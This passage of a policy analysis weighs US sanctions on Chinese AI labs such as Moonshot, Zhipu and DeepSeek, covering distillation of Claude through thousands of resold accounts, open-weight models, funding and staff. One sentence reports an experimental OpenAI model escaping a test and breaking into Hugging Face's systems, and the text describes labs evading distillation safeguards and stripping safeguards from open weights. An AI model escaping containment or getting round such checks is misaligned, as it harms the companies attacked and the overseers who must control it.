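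| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot has denied the accusation. Only Anthropic can see all of this traffic, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The total also overstates the number of answers the labs copied for training. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot reportedly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. But even a tenth of Moonshot's exchanges would be far more than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

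The labs also used Claude to help with research. Zhipu used it to write tasks and score training data, and Alibaba used it to help build the software in which its models are trained. Chinese models are now good enough for some of this work, but their outputs are less useful as training data for a lab that wants to catch up with the best American models.

A lab would keep the answers it had already collected, but they go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during a MiniMax distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

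#### The GLM-5.5 delay

Anthropic now blocks requests that look like distillation and asks suspicious users to prove their identity. These safeguards may already be slowing the Chinese labs. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed person partly blamed the delay on tougher safeguards against distillation.

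This is weak evidence of how much the safeguards slowed Zhipu. Models of that size often run late, and Zhipu was also starting to use a data centre with Chinese chips. But a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed that company's work too. Anthropic also says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to two US models that it thought had weaker safeguards.

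Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models since OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. A lab can therefore get around one company's safeguards if another American company has a good model that is easier to reach.

### What would a designation add?

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and OpenAI has blocked its developer service there since 2024. Both also forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Chinese labs therefore mostly work through middlemen, who open accounts with false names and stolen cards and resell access. A designation would add a legal ban, but it would not make the lab easier for either company to recognise.

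Recognizing a lab's accounts is often the hard part of cutting off its access. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary user might send. Zhipu's pipeline for extracting reasoning was easier to spot, since it averaged about 280 exchanges a day from each of 273 accounts.

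If the US blocked Moonshot, the main effect would be on the American companies with the weakest checks. Each company now decides how much to spend on catching distillation. The risk of civil penalties would give all of them a stronger reason to verify their customers, as it would for cloud companies. OFAC would probably be lenient towards a company that had made a serious effort and been deceived.

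A designation could also discourage the more respectable middlemen. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. An American vendor could not legally sell such records to a blocked lab, and a European one might refuse for fear of losing its American customers. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company. Under the 50 Percent Rule, blocking MiniMax would probably block the shell too. A designation would do much less to deter resellers that already break the law by using stolen cards.

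If one lab were blocked, its Chinese rivals could still collect answers from US models. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the companies already share some middlemen. A blocked lab could buy transcripts from one of these middlemen in yuan, without contacting an American company.

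## Can sanctions reach open-source code and published model weights?

A designation cannot take back code or models that a lab has already downloaded, and it would do little to keep new ones from reaching the lab. It would have more effect on models the lab itself publishes. American companies could probably keep using copies they had downloaded for free, though no court has ruled on this. Paying the lab for the right to sell access to a model would be much harder to defend.

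### Software and models the lab downloads

Labs build much of their work on free software. Many use PyTorch to train models and vLLM to run them for users. Both licences let anyone use and change the code, and neither program needs permission from an American server to run, so copies already in Beijing would keep working.

New versions would be almost as easy to get, because the developers publish them for everyone at once. An engineer at the lab could download them from a Chinese copy of the project. US export rules also exempt widely published software, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the rule did not cover open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The department dropped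 the rule four months later.

A sanctioned lab would lose help that Americans gave specifically to it. An American volunteer who fixed a fault in vLLM at the lab's request might be providing it with a prohibited service, but probably would not be if they fixed the same fault for all users.

### Starting from a rival's model

A lab can also download another lab's open-weight model and improve it, which saves most of the compute needed for training. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, nearly all of them in the first stage, training on general text. It then used about 147,000 more to turn V3 into R1, its reasoning model. Another lab that started from V3's published weights could have skipped about 95% of the combined total. Labs now use far more compute in the later stages, though. xAI said in 2025 that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute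 as the first stage. A lab that wants to improve on a leading model today therefore needs much more compute than DeepSeek needed for R1.

The improved model can beat the best closed ones at a particular job. Harvey, an American company that makes software for lawyers, built its Harvey Tenet model on Kimi K3 and said the model did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). A blocked lab could do something similar with the limited compute it had left, but Harvey's result is weak evidence of how such a model would perform outside legal work.

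Serving users is expensive even if the model is free. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes 12 of these chips, and serving many users takes more. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A lab that lost its rented chips would be short of computing capacity whether it served its own model or a rival's.

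A blocked lab would also depend on what its rivals chose to publish. Alibaba has experimented with keeping the most advanced version of its Qwen model on its own cloud, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. If other Chinese labs did the same, the blocked lab would have to pay them for access or work from older models.

### How far behind are open models?

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier it had estimated a lag of about a year. Judging by Kimi K3, the gap still seems fairly small. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) said in July that the gap might now be quarters rather than years. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) said in September that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the leading US models.

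These comparisons leave out models that companies are still testing, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger. It could also grow if tougher safeguards make it harder for Chinese labs to train on US models' answers.

How much an open model would help depends on which lab the US blocked. A developer a year behind the leaders could reach K3's level almost at once, if it had the chips to run it. Moonshot would gain much less, because it already makes one of the best open models. A blocked French or Emirati developer could also use Chinese weights, which would be easier to get than Chinese chips.

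### Does a lab still own what it has published?

Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27, 2026. Suppose a company in Ohio downloaded them the next day and the Treasury blocked Moonshot a month later. The company would then need a licence to deal in Moonshot's property, so it matters whether the downloaded copy counts as Moonshot's property.

The company owns the disk that holds K3's weights, but Moonshot may own the copyright in them. This is uncertain because US copyright law protects only what a human creates, and an automatic process produces the weights. Moonshot also claims rights under the licence that comes with the files. OFAC's broad definition of property includes copyrights, so the government has a reasonable argument that anyone who uses K3 is dealing in Moonshot's property.

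The most useful precedent for the Ohio company is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). OFAC had blocked Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, after North Korean hackers used it to launder money. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court found that the developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove some of the service's code. The court reasoned that nobody could own that code or stop others from using it, so it was not property and OFAC could not block it. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

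Moonshot cannot change or withdraw a downloaded copy of K3 either, but its licence limits who may sell access to the model, so it still claims the right to stop some people from using it. DeepSeek's R1 has a much freer licence and is closer to the Tornado Cash code, although DeepSeek keeps whatever copyright it has. Another difference is that OFAC tried to sanction the Tornado Cash code itself, while its power to block a company like Moonshot is not in doubt. The Tornado Cash decision also binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so federal courts in other states could rule differently.

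### The exemption for informational materials

Even if the copy is partly Moonshot's property, the government may have no power to restrict it. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Congress amended the Act in 1988 and 1994 to bar the President from using it to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The exemption covers commercial trade and any format. The Act's non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs and news feeds.

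Whether model weights belong on the list is an open question. They are a file of numbers that anyone can copy, and Congress said the format does not matter. According to Interconnected, former Biden administration official Peter Harrell has argued that downloading an open model could be an exempt transfer of information. In June 2026, Legion Legaltech made a similar argument about a closed model, Claude Fable 5, when it sued over a Commerce Department order that cut off foreigners' access. But nobody reads weights as they would a book. A judge might decide they are closer to a machine part than to a film, particularly if the government showed that the model could help someone break into computer systems.

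OFAC also reads the exemption narrowly. Under its regulations for several programmes, the material must already exist in full at the time of the deal, and US persons may not help a blocked party to create, improve or market it. In 2003 the agency told the IEEE, an association of engineers, that it needed a licence to edit papers by Iranian authors, though the agency reversed that position the following year. On OFAC's reading, the K3 files that Moonshot published in July could be exempt, but a version that Moonshot adapted for an American customer would not be.

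#### The TikTok rulings

Courts last tested the exemption on a large Chinese technology company in 2020. That August, President Trump used IEEPA to forbid transactions with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the Commerce Department then banned app stores from offering the app and American companies from hosting it. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington suspended the download ban in September. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania suspended the other restrictions in October, in a case brought by three TikTok creators, and Nichols also suspended them in December.

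The government argued that it was regulating business deals, not the videos on the app. Both judges answered that banning those deals would still stop the videos from crossing the border, and that Congress had also forbidden indirect regulation. A company that hosts K3 could make the same argument against a ban on hosting it.

But the judges were protecting the videos and messages of TikTok's users, and they did not decide whether the app's own code was informational. K3's closest equivalent to those videos and messages would be the answers it generates. If a server in Virginia generates them for a customer in Ohio, nothing crosses a border, so the exemption may not apply. The US had also not imposed blocking sanctions on ByteDance. The rulings were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the ban in 2021 before any appeals court had decided the question.

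#### Other laws

The exemption would also limit a Commerce Department programme that some officials see as an alternative to sanctions, because the department gets its power to block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries through an executive order issued under IEEPA.

The 2022 trade-secrets law is less clear. The entry for one of the MiraclePlus funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), makes an exception for imported goods but not for information. However, under the law the President blocks property by using IEEPA, so a court would probably conclude that IEEPA's limits still apply.

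Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law. It did this with TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A law against published weights might face a stronger free-speech challenge, and it would be hard to enforce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, as quoted by Slashdot, that a ban on Chinese open models was "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available online.

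The government has more freedom to restrict what it uses itself. In October 2026 it ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, an order that China's commerce ministry called discriminatory, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### Kimi K3 on an American cloud

In February 2026, Amazon's cloud business began offering Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, along with models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). Cloud companies did not need a contract with Moonshot to do this, but Moonshot changed the terms with K3. The new licence, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months.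 Every large cloud company is far above that limit.

Suppose an American cloud company ignores the licence condition. It downloads K3, runs it on its own servers and charges customers for it, without signing an agreement with Moonshot or paying it. If the Treasury then blocks Moonshot, the government would have to show that the weights are Moonshot's property and that the exemption does not cover them to make the cloud company stop. The breach of the licence might help the government a little, because Moonshot could have a claim for damages, which is also property, but the company is not providing Moonshot with any money or services.

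Suppose the cloud company has a contract that gives Moonshot 30% of its revenue from K3. In July, most hosts charged $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that a customer sent and $15 per million that the model generated. A request with 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out would cost 4.5 cents, and Moonshot's share would be 1.35 cents. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, the cloud company would have to freeze whatever it owed, and each further request would increase its debt to a blocked party. The government would not need to settle who owns the weights, because the contract itself is property in which Moonshot has an interest.

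Moonshot could still argue that its 30% is the price of a finished file, since the exemption covers commercial trade and lets an American distributor pay a blocked studio for a finished film. But the contract would probably involve more than a file. Moonshot and the US cloud companies also discussed data access and how to audit token use, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*, and OFAC would call much of that a continuing service. Its regulations also exclude from the exemption royalties on improvements that Americans make to imported material, which could affect a company like Harvey if it owed Moonshot a share of its sales.

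China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking a revenue share of up to 30% from the three American companies. Amazon agreed to a deal within a month. Its Bedrock service had added K3 by September 21 and the revenue sharing had begun, according to 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026), which did not give the percentage. Moonshot was still negotiating with other foreign cloud companies and had reached a similar agreement with Alibaba.

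A designation would therefore now disrupt an existing contract. Amazon would have to stop paying Moonshot, and it would probably remove K3 as well, since it would have little reason to test the law for one model among many. Its customers could still download the weights and run them on servers they rent from Amazon, as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes. But analysts cited by China Money Network (2026) say most companies would struggle to run a model this large themselves. So Moonshot would lose many of its American users as well as Amazon's payments.

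Moonshot could keep publishing models, as Sberbank has done since the US blocked it. Moonshot could also return to its older licence, which let cloud companies host its models without a contract. That would make the models harder for sanctions to reach, but the company would earn nothing from American clouds.

### Would restricting open models make people safer?

Safety is a separate reason to restrict Chinese open models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says K3's coding skills, low price and lack of guardrails have alarmed national security officials. Once the weights are public, users can also remove any safeguards a model has. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the UK AI Security Institute found this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples.

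Gomes nevertheless argues that restrictions may move the risk elsewhere instead of reducing it, because people who lose approved access turn to informal channels and to foreign providers that regulators cannot see. The evidence is indirect and includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people evade restrictions, but not that more harm follows. Gomes also notes that researchers removed the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service for customising models. However, OpenAI can monitor or close that service, while Moonshot cannot monitor or shut down a copy of K3 on someone else's servers.

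Open models also help defenders. According to the Atlantic Council, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack.

Companies disagree about restricting Chinese AI models, and most have money at stake. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter in July defending open weights. Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and cloud services that such models run on. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's abilities and the risk of misuse. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) similarly proposes that any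 model, American or Chinese, might have to pass tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could sell it in the United States.

The case for restriction is strongest before a lab publishes a dangerous model, but that is when US sanctions on a Chinese lab have the least direct influence over the decision to publish. After publication, a ban mostly affects people who obey it. K3 is a partial exception because it is so large that anyone who wants to misuse it must either own a dozen or more expensive chips or rent them from a company that can watch for abuse. If Amazon stopped offering K3, some of those users would move to hosts that watch less closely, the kind of displacement Gomes describes.

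Blocking Moonshot might also leave it with less money to train the next model, which would be a safety benefit if that model were dangerous. But the White House's complaints against Moonshot are about distillation and banned chips. A designation on either ground would not depend on how safe Moonshot's models were, so better safeguards would not get it off the list.

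## Could state money replace foreign investors?

Chinese state money could probably replace any foreign investment that a blocked Chinese lab lost. DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two rounds in 2026, apparently without any American investors, and state-owned companies and funds supplied about a fifth of it. A designation would disrupt Moonshot more than DeepSeek, because some of Moonshot's early investors paid in dollars and it plans to list in Hong Kong with help from Goldman Sachs. But Chinese labs' shortage of advanced chips is more serious than any shortage of money, and state investment can't fix it if no one will sell them the chips.

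### Who finances the Chinese labs?

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, reports a first round of about 51 billion yuan in June and a second of about 105.5 billion yuan that valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan. Moonshot closed a $3.5 billion round in July, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile (*Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, China Money Network, 2026).

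| Developer | Latest funding | Main owners or backers | Foreign capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $15.8bn, at a valuation of about $92bn | Founder Liang Wenfeng, Tencent, the battery maker CATL | No foreign company apparent in the second round |
| Moonshot | $3.5bn at $35bn, then talks at $50bn | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, HSG, IDG Capital, China Mobile | Share not published |
| MiniMax | About $2bn in July 2026, after listing in January | Alibaba (about 11%), public shareholders | Foreigners can buy its shares in Hong Kong |
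| Alibaba's and Tencent's AI units | Parents' profits and borrowing | Public shareholders | Large. Prosus, a Dutch company, owns over a fifth of Tencent |
| ByteDance's AI unit | Parent's profits | Founder, staff and investment firms | Global investment firms held about 60% in 2023 |

The AI units of the three large companies do not need their own investors. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, and ByteDance reportedly planned to invest about 160 billion yuan in 2026 alone. Blocking one of these units would not automatically block its parent, because the 50 Percent Rule extends blocking only from owners to the companies they own. Blocking the parent would be a much bigger step, given how many Americans own Alibaba's shares.

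#### DeepSeek's second round

DeepSeek has not commented on the size of its second round, but Chinese company records support the reported figure. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that 31 outside investors joined a partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. The register lists Tencent's share of the partnership as 9.5653% (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*). If Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, as the press reported, the whole partnership paid about 104.5 billion. The national AI fund, which is not among the 31, reportedly added 1 billion, for a total of about 105.5 billion.

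The same method puts the state's share at 28.7 billion yuan ($4.3 billion), or 27% of the round. China Mobile and CITIC Securities each paid about 8 billion yuan, an affiliate of China Life 5 billion, China Telecom 3 billion, entities linked to the investment bank CICC 2 billion, an affiliate of the chipmaker SMIC 1.7 billion, and the AI fund 1 billion. CNews, citing The Information, gives the same percentage and puts the state's share of the first round at 2%.

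Most of this state money came from state-owned companies that wanted a popular investment. The national AI fund, which exists to support the industry, supplied less than 4% of it. DeepSeek had so many willing investors that it turned some away and refused to negotiate terms with others, according to 杨. The round therefore shows that a leading Chinese lab can raise a great deal of money at home while it is doing well, but it is weaker evidence that investors would rescue a lab the US had just blocked.

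The investors in the partnership have no votes in DeepSeek. Liang still controls about 67% of the company, according to a calculation in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). His control protects DeepSeek from its investors, but if the US blocked him personally, the 50 Percent Rule would probably block DeepSeek too.

Some of DeepSeek's Chinese backers also have American business to protect. Jiuan Medical's Hong Kong subsidiary indirectly invested 750 million yuan in DeepSeek's first funding round, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). Jiuan owns iHealth, which sold large numbers of Covid tests in the United States, so Jiuan might not want to invest again if DeepSeek were blocked.

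### What happens to an American shareholder?

Suppose an American pension fund owns 1% of Moonshot when the Treasury blocks the company. At July's valuation, the stake is worth $350 million. The fund keeps its shares but cannot sell them or buy more without a licence, and any dividend must go into a blocked account.

OFAC sometimes lets American shareholders sell their shares in a company it has blocked. In April 2018 it blocked Rusal, a Russian aluminium company listed in Hong Kong, and gave US persons about a month to sell their shares to foreigners, a deadline it later extended. Rusal's share price fell by about half on the first day of trading after the announcement. The US lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Rusal's main owner gave up control.

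The shareholders bear most of this loss at first. When an American fund sells its Moonshot shares to a Chinese one, Moonshot keeps the American fund's original investment and receives nothing from the sale. The company suffers later if it has to sell new shares at a lower price. At a $50 billion valuation, Moonshot could raise $3 billion by selling new shares equal to 6% of its existing ones. At $25 billion, it would have to sell twice as many.

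Americans who invested through a foreign fund are less exposed. HSG, Sequoia's Chinese arm until the two separated, would not have to freeze its own stake if it is not a US person. But any Americans on its staff would have to stay out of decisions about the lab, and the fund would need careful legal advice before sending proceeds from the lab's shares to American clients.

### Moonshot's Hong Kong listing

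Like many Chinese start-ups, Moonshot raised dollars through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Before it lists, it plans to close that company, buy back early investors' shares and have them reinvest the money in its main business in mainland China, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026).

If Moonshot were designated in the middle of this process, it could not send dollars through New York to buy back the shares. American investors that had already sold could not reinvest, and those that had not would own frozen shares in a holding company that Moonshot was trying to close.

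Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in September. At the time it hoped to raise about $3 billion, but 钛媒体 cites a later Bloomberg report that put the figure at up to $5 billion, to be raised in the first quarter of 2027. Moonshot has also considered listing in Shanghai at the same time, partly because of the long queue of companies in Hong Kong, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026).

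Moonshot's banks are Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and CICC. If the US blocked the company, Goldman would have to withdraw unless OFAC allowed it to continue. Deutsche Bank is German but has a large business in New York, so it would very likely leave too. CICC could try to sell the shares to investors in mainland China, Hong Kong and the Gulf. It would also have to find lawyers and auditors willing to sign the documents, and many of the usual firms are American or belong to international networks with American members.

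A blocked lab would also lose investment from index funds, which buy the shares in a published index. American companies manage many of the largest of these funds. When the US banned Americans from buying certain Chinese shares in 2020 and 2021, the main index companies removed many of those shares from their indexes. They would probably leave out a blocked lab too, and European funds that follow the same indexes would then not buy its shares.

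SenseTime listed in Hong Kong under a US restriction milder than blocking sanctions. In December 2021, days before its shares were due to start trading, the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American buyers and listed before the end of the month, raising about $740 million. Chinese state-backed funds were among the main buyers. But the US had not frozen SenseTime's property or forbidden Americans to do other business with it, so its foreign banks had much less to fear than Moonshot's would.

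The state could afford to replace foreign buyers. State investors put about $4.3 billion into DeepSeek's second round, nearly as much as Moonshot's listing might raise in total. Moonshot could also list only in Shanghai, as DeepSeek reportedly plans to do in 2027. Mainland markets have fewer foreign investors, and payments there are in yuan.

### Limits that already apply

#### American limits

The US already restricts American investment in Chinese AI labs. Since January 2025, a Treasury programme has prohibited US persons from buying private stakes in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must notify the Treasury of investments in companies with smaller models, down to 10²³ operations. Stricter limits apply to investments in companies whose models are designed for certain uses, such as military ones.

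A common estimate of a model's training compute is six operations per active parameter (the parameters it uses at any one time) per training token. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the limit. An American fund could therefore have invested in a lab whose largest model was V3, as long as the fund notified the Treasury. Moonshot's K3 has about four times as many total parameters as V3 and is more likely to exceed the limit.

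The Treasury moved in October 2026 to widen its restrictions on AI, chip and biotechnology deals in China and Russia, according to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026).

The programme generally exempts publicly traded shares and does not force anyone to sell a stake bought before 2025, so an American can still buy MiniMax shares in Hong Kong. A designation would end such purchases, freeze older stakes, and stop American banks, lawyers and brokers from working for the lab. It would add little for a private lab seeking new American money, because the programme already forbids most such deals.

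#### Chinese limits

China is also making its labs less dependent on foreign capital. Moonshot changed its corporate structure after Chinese regulators introduced new measures, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. China's securities regulator must also approve a Hong Kong listing. These rules do not shut out foreign investors completely. 钛媒体 reports that Moonshot's investors may still be able to deal in dollars through entities outside the mainland. But a designation cannot reach dollar investors that have already left.

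### How much state money is there?

China has several large sources of state money for AI, though most also pay for chip factories, data centres and companies that do not train leading models.

| Source | Size | Purpose | Known spending on AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, third phase | 344bn yuan ($51bn) | Chips and chipmaking, over about 15 years | Mostly through the AI fund |
| National AI fund | 60bn yuan ($9bn) | AI companies | About 2bn yuan in DeepSeek |
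| Bank of China programme | 1tn yuan ($150bn) over five years | Loans and other finance for the whole AI industry | Not published |
| Shanghai compute vouchers, 2025 | 600m yuan ($90m) | Part of companies' bills for computing power | Not published |

These amounts overlap, because the chip fund supplied nearly all of the AI fund's money. They are also ceilings or promises, and the funds publish little about what they have spent. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese governments would invest up to 400 billion yuan in AI that year, but much of this was for buildings, power and equipment.

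State money also reaches labs indirectly. Several state-owned banks hold small stakes in DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund, according to Securities Times (证券时报). The fund's purpose is environmental investment, which suggests officials can interpret a mandate broadly when they want to support a lab.

How far state money would go depends on the lab. The national AI fund alone could pay for MiniMax's research and development for 15 years at about $600 million a year. But Shanghai's whole voucher budget was only slightly more than MiniMax paid Alibaba for cloud services in six months.

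An American lab costs far more to run. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend about $22 billion in 2025, and at that rate it would use up the AI fund in five months. DeepSeek's two rounds together would have covered OpenAI's spending for about a year. The leading American companies have grown a great deal since then. Yicai, which published 刘's report, put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, more than DeepSeek raised in its second round.

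China could still afford to match OpenAI's 2025 spending of $22 billion, which is about 147 billion yuan, or roughly 0.5% of what China's central and local governments spend in a year. The existing funds are too small to pay for this every year, but the government could create larger ones.

A blocked French developer would find it harder to replace its investors. Mistral's largest outside investor in 2025 was ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines and has a large American business, and several American venture firms also own shares. France's public investment bank is much smaller than the Chinese funds. An Emirati developer could turn to sovereign funds with hundreds of billions of dollars, but those funds might refuse because they have so much invested in the United States.

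### Strengths and weaknesses of state money

State investors can wait longer for a profit than a venture fund can, and some have little left to lose in America. China Mobile and China Telecom lost their New York listings in 2021, and SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, so Washington would find it hard to deter them from investing in a blocked lab. Large state banks are easier to deter, as their caution over Russian payments showed. A blocked lab would therefore be safer selling shares to a state telecoms company than borrowing from the Bank of China.

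State investors have also wasted a lot of money. A chip factory in Wuhan, budgeted at 128 billion yuan and backed by local officials, closed in 2021 without producing chips commercially. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run the national chip fund. In early 2025, Chinese media reported that up to 80% of the country's new computing capacity was idle, much of it in data centres that local governments had encouraged. Labs would use more of it now that they are short of compute, but some of these sites have old chips or connections too slow for training.

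DeepSeek has avoided some of these problems by leaving its founder in charge of the money. Its second round took only about three months, so state investors can move quickly when a private company leads the deal. But their own rules can still keep them out, and 杨 reports that one state investor stayed out because it was not allowed to invest through a partnership.

Political direction could harm a lab more than waste does. The national AI fund received voting rights in DeepSeek and can sell its shares at any time, while commercial investors accepted a five-year ban on selling, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). The fund's votes hardly matter, because it owned only about 0.28% of the company after the first round. But the government can influence a Chinese lab without owning shares. Officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek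 to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, and the attempt failed. In July 2026 officials also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). With such a limit, MiniMax could lose most of its foreign sales even without American sanctions.

### When there is nothing to buy

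New investment lets a lab immediately hire more people or rent more chips, but it helps much less if the chips do not exist or their maker is not allowed to sell them. DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round partly because Nvidia's advanced chips had become more expensive, according to CNews. Some of the extra money will therefore only cover higher prices.

DeepSeek's second funding round is already large compared with China's supply of chips. At Epoch AI's assumed price, all the Ascend 950 chips with fast memory that Huawei will make in 2026 would cost about $6.4 billion, or about 40% of the round. DeepSeek will not get them all, because other Chinese labs want them too. If the state gave a blocked lab another $5 billion, the lab could outbid some of its rivals, but Huawei could not make more chips that year.

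Money is more useful for things China can build. DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). China can supply the structure, power and cooling. State money can also pay for factories that make chips and memory, which is the chip fund's main job. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have invested in DeepSeek, though each needs money for its own factories. If CXMT learns to make fast memory in large quantities, that will help a blocked lab more than another funding round would.

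## Would a lab lose the people it needs?

A Chinese lab would probably lose few of its current researchers if it were designated. US citizens and permanent residents would have to leave, but more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers are known have never worked or studied outside China. The lab would have more trouble recruiting, because nobody who wanted to keep a US passport or green card could join it.

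### Who would have to stop work

Whether someone would have to stop working for a blocked lab depends on their citizenship, immigration status and location, not on whether they were educated in the United States.

| Person | Position after a designation |
|---|---|
| US citizen in the Beijing office | Must stop |
| Chinese national with a green card, working in Singapore | Must stop |
| Chinese national in a California office | Must stop while in the United States |
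| American professor who advises the lab | Must stop |
| Chinese national in Beijing with a Stanford doctorate | May continue |
| British engineer in London | May continue, if a bank will handle the salary |

Leaving could cost employees money. The lab's money is blocked property, so an American employee would need a licence even to accept a final month's pay. Shares in the lab would be as hard to sell as an American fund's stake. A wind-down licence might cover the pay, depending on its terms.

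The lab would also have to close any American office. DeepSeek has no known research office in the United States, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have employed AI researchers there. Outside China, the French developer Mistral has an office in Palo Alto, and MBZUAI, an Emirati university that trains large models, has a laboratory in Silicon Valley.

Research partnerships are harder to classify. An American university could not run a joint project with a blocked lab, but its researchers could still read the lab's papers, and the exemption for informational materials might protect some joint publications. Institutions may also restrict more than the law requires. In May 2019, after the US put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineers' association IEEE barred the company's staff from reviewing papers, then reversed itself within days.

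### Visas and named executives

Foreign staff in a blocked company's American office could lose the right to stay if they lost their jobs, because many work visas depend on the job. Blocking the company does not automatically cancel those visas. A person with an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave.

The 2022 trade-secrets law lets the government bar a sanctioned company's officers and controlling shareholders from entering the United States. The State Department did not use this measure against the MiraclePlus funds. But if it sanctions an individual under the law, that person loses any US visa and access to property under US jurisdiction.

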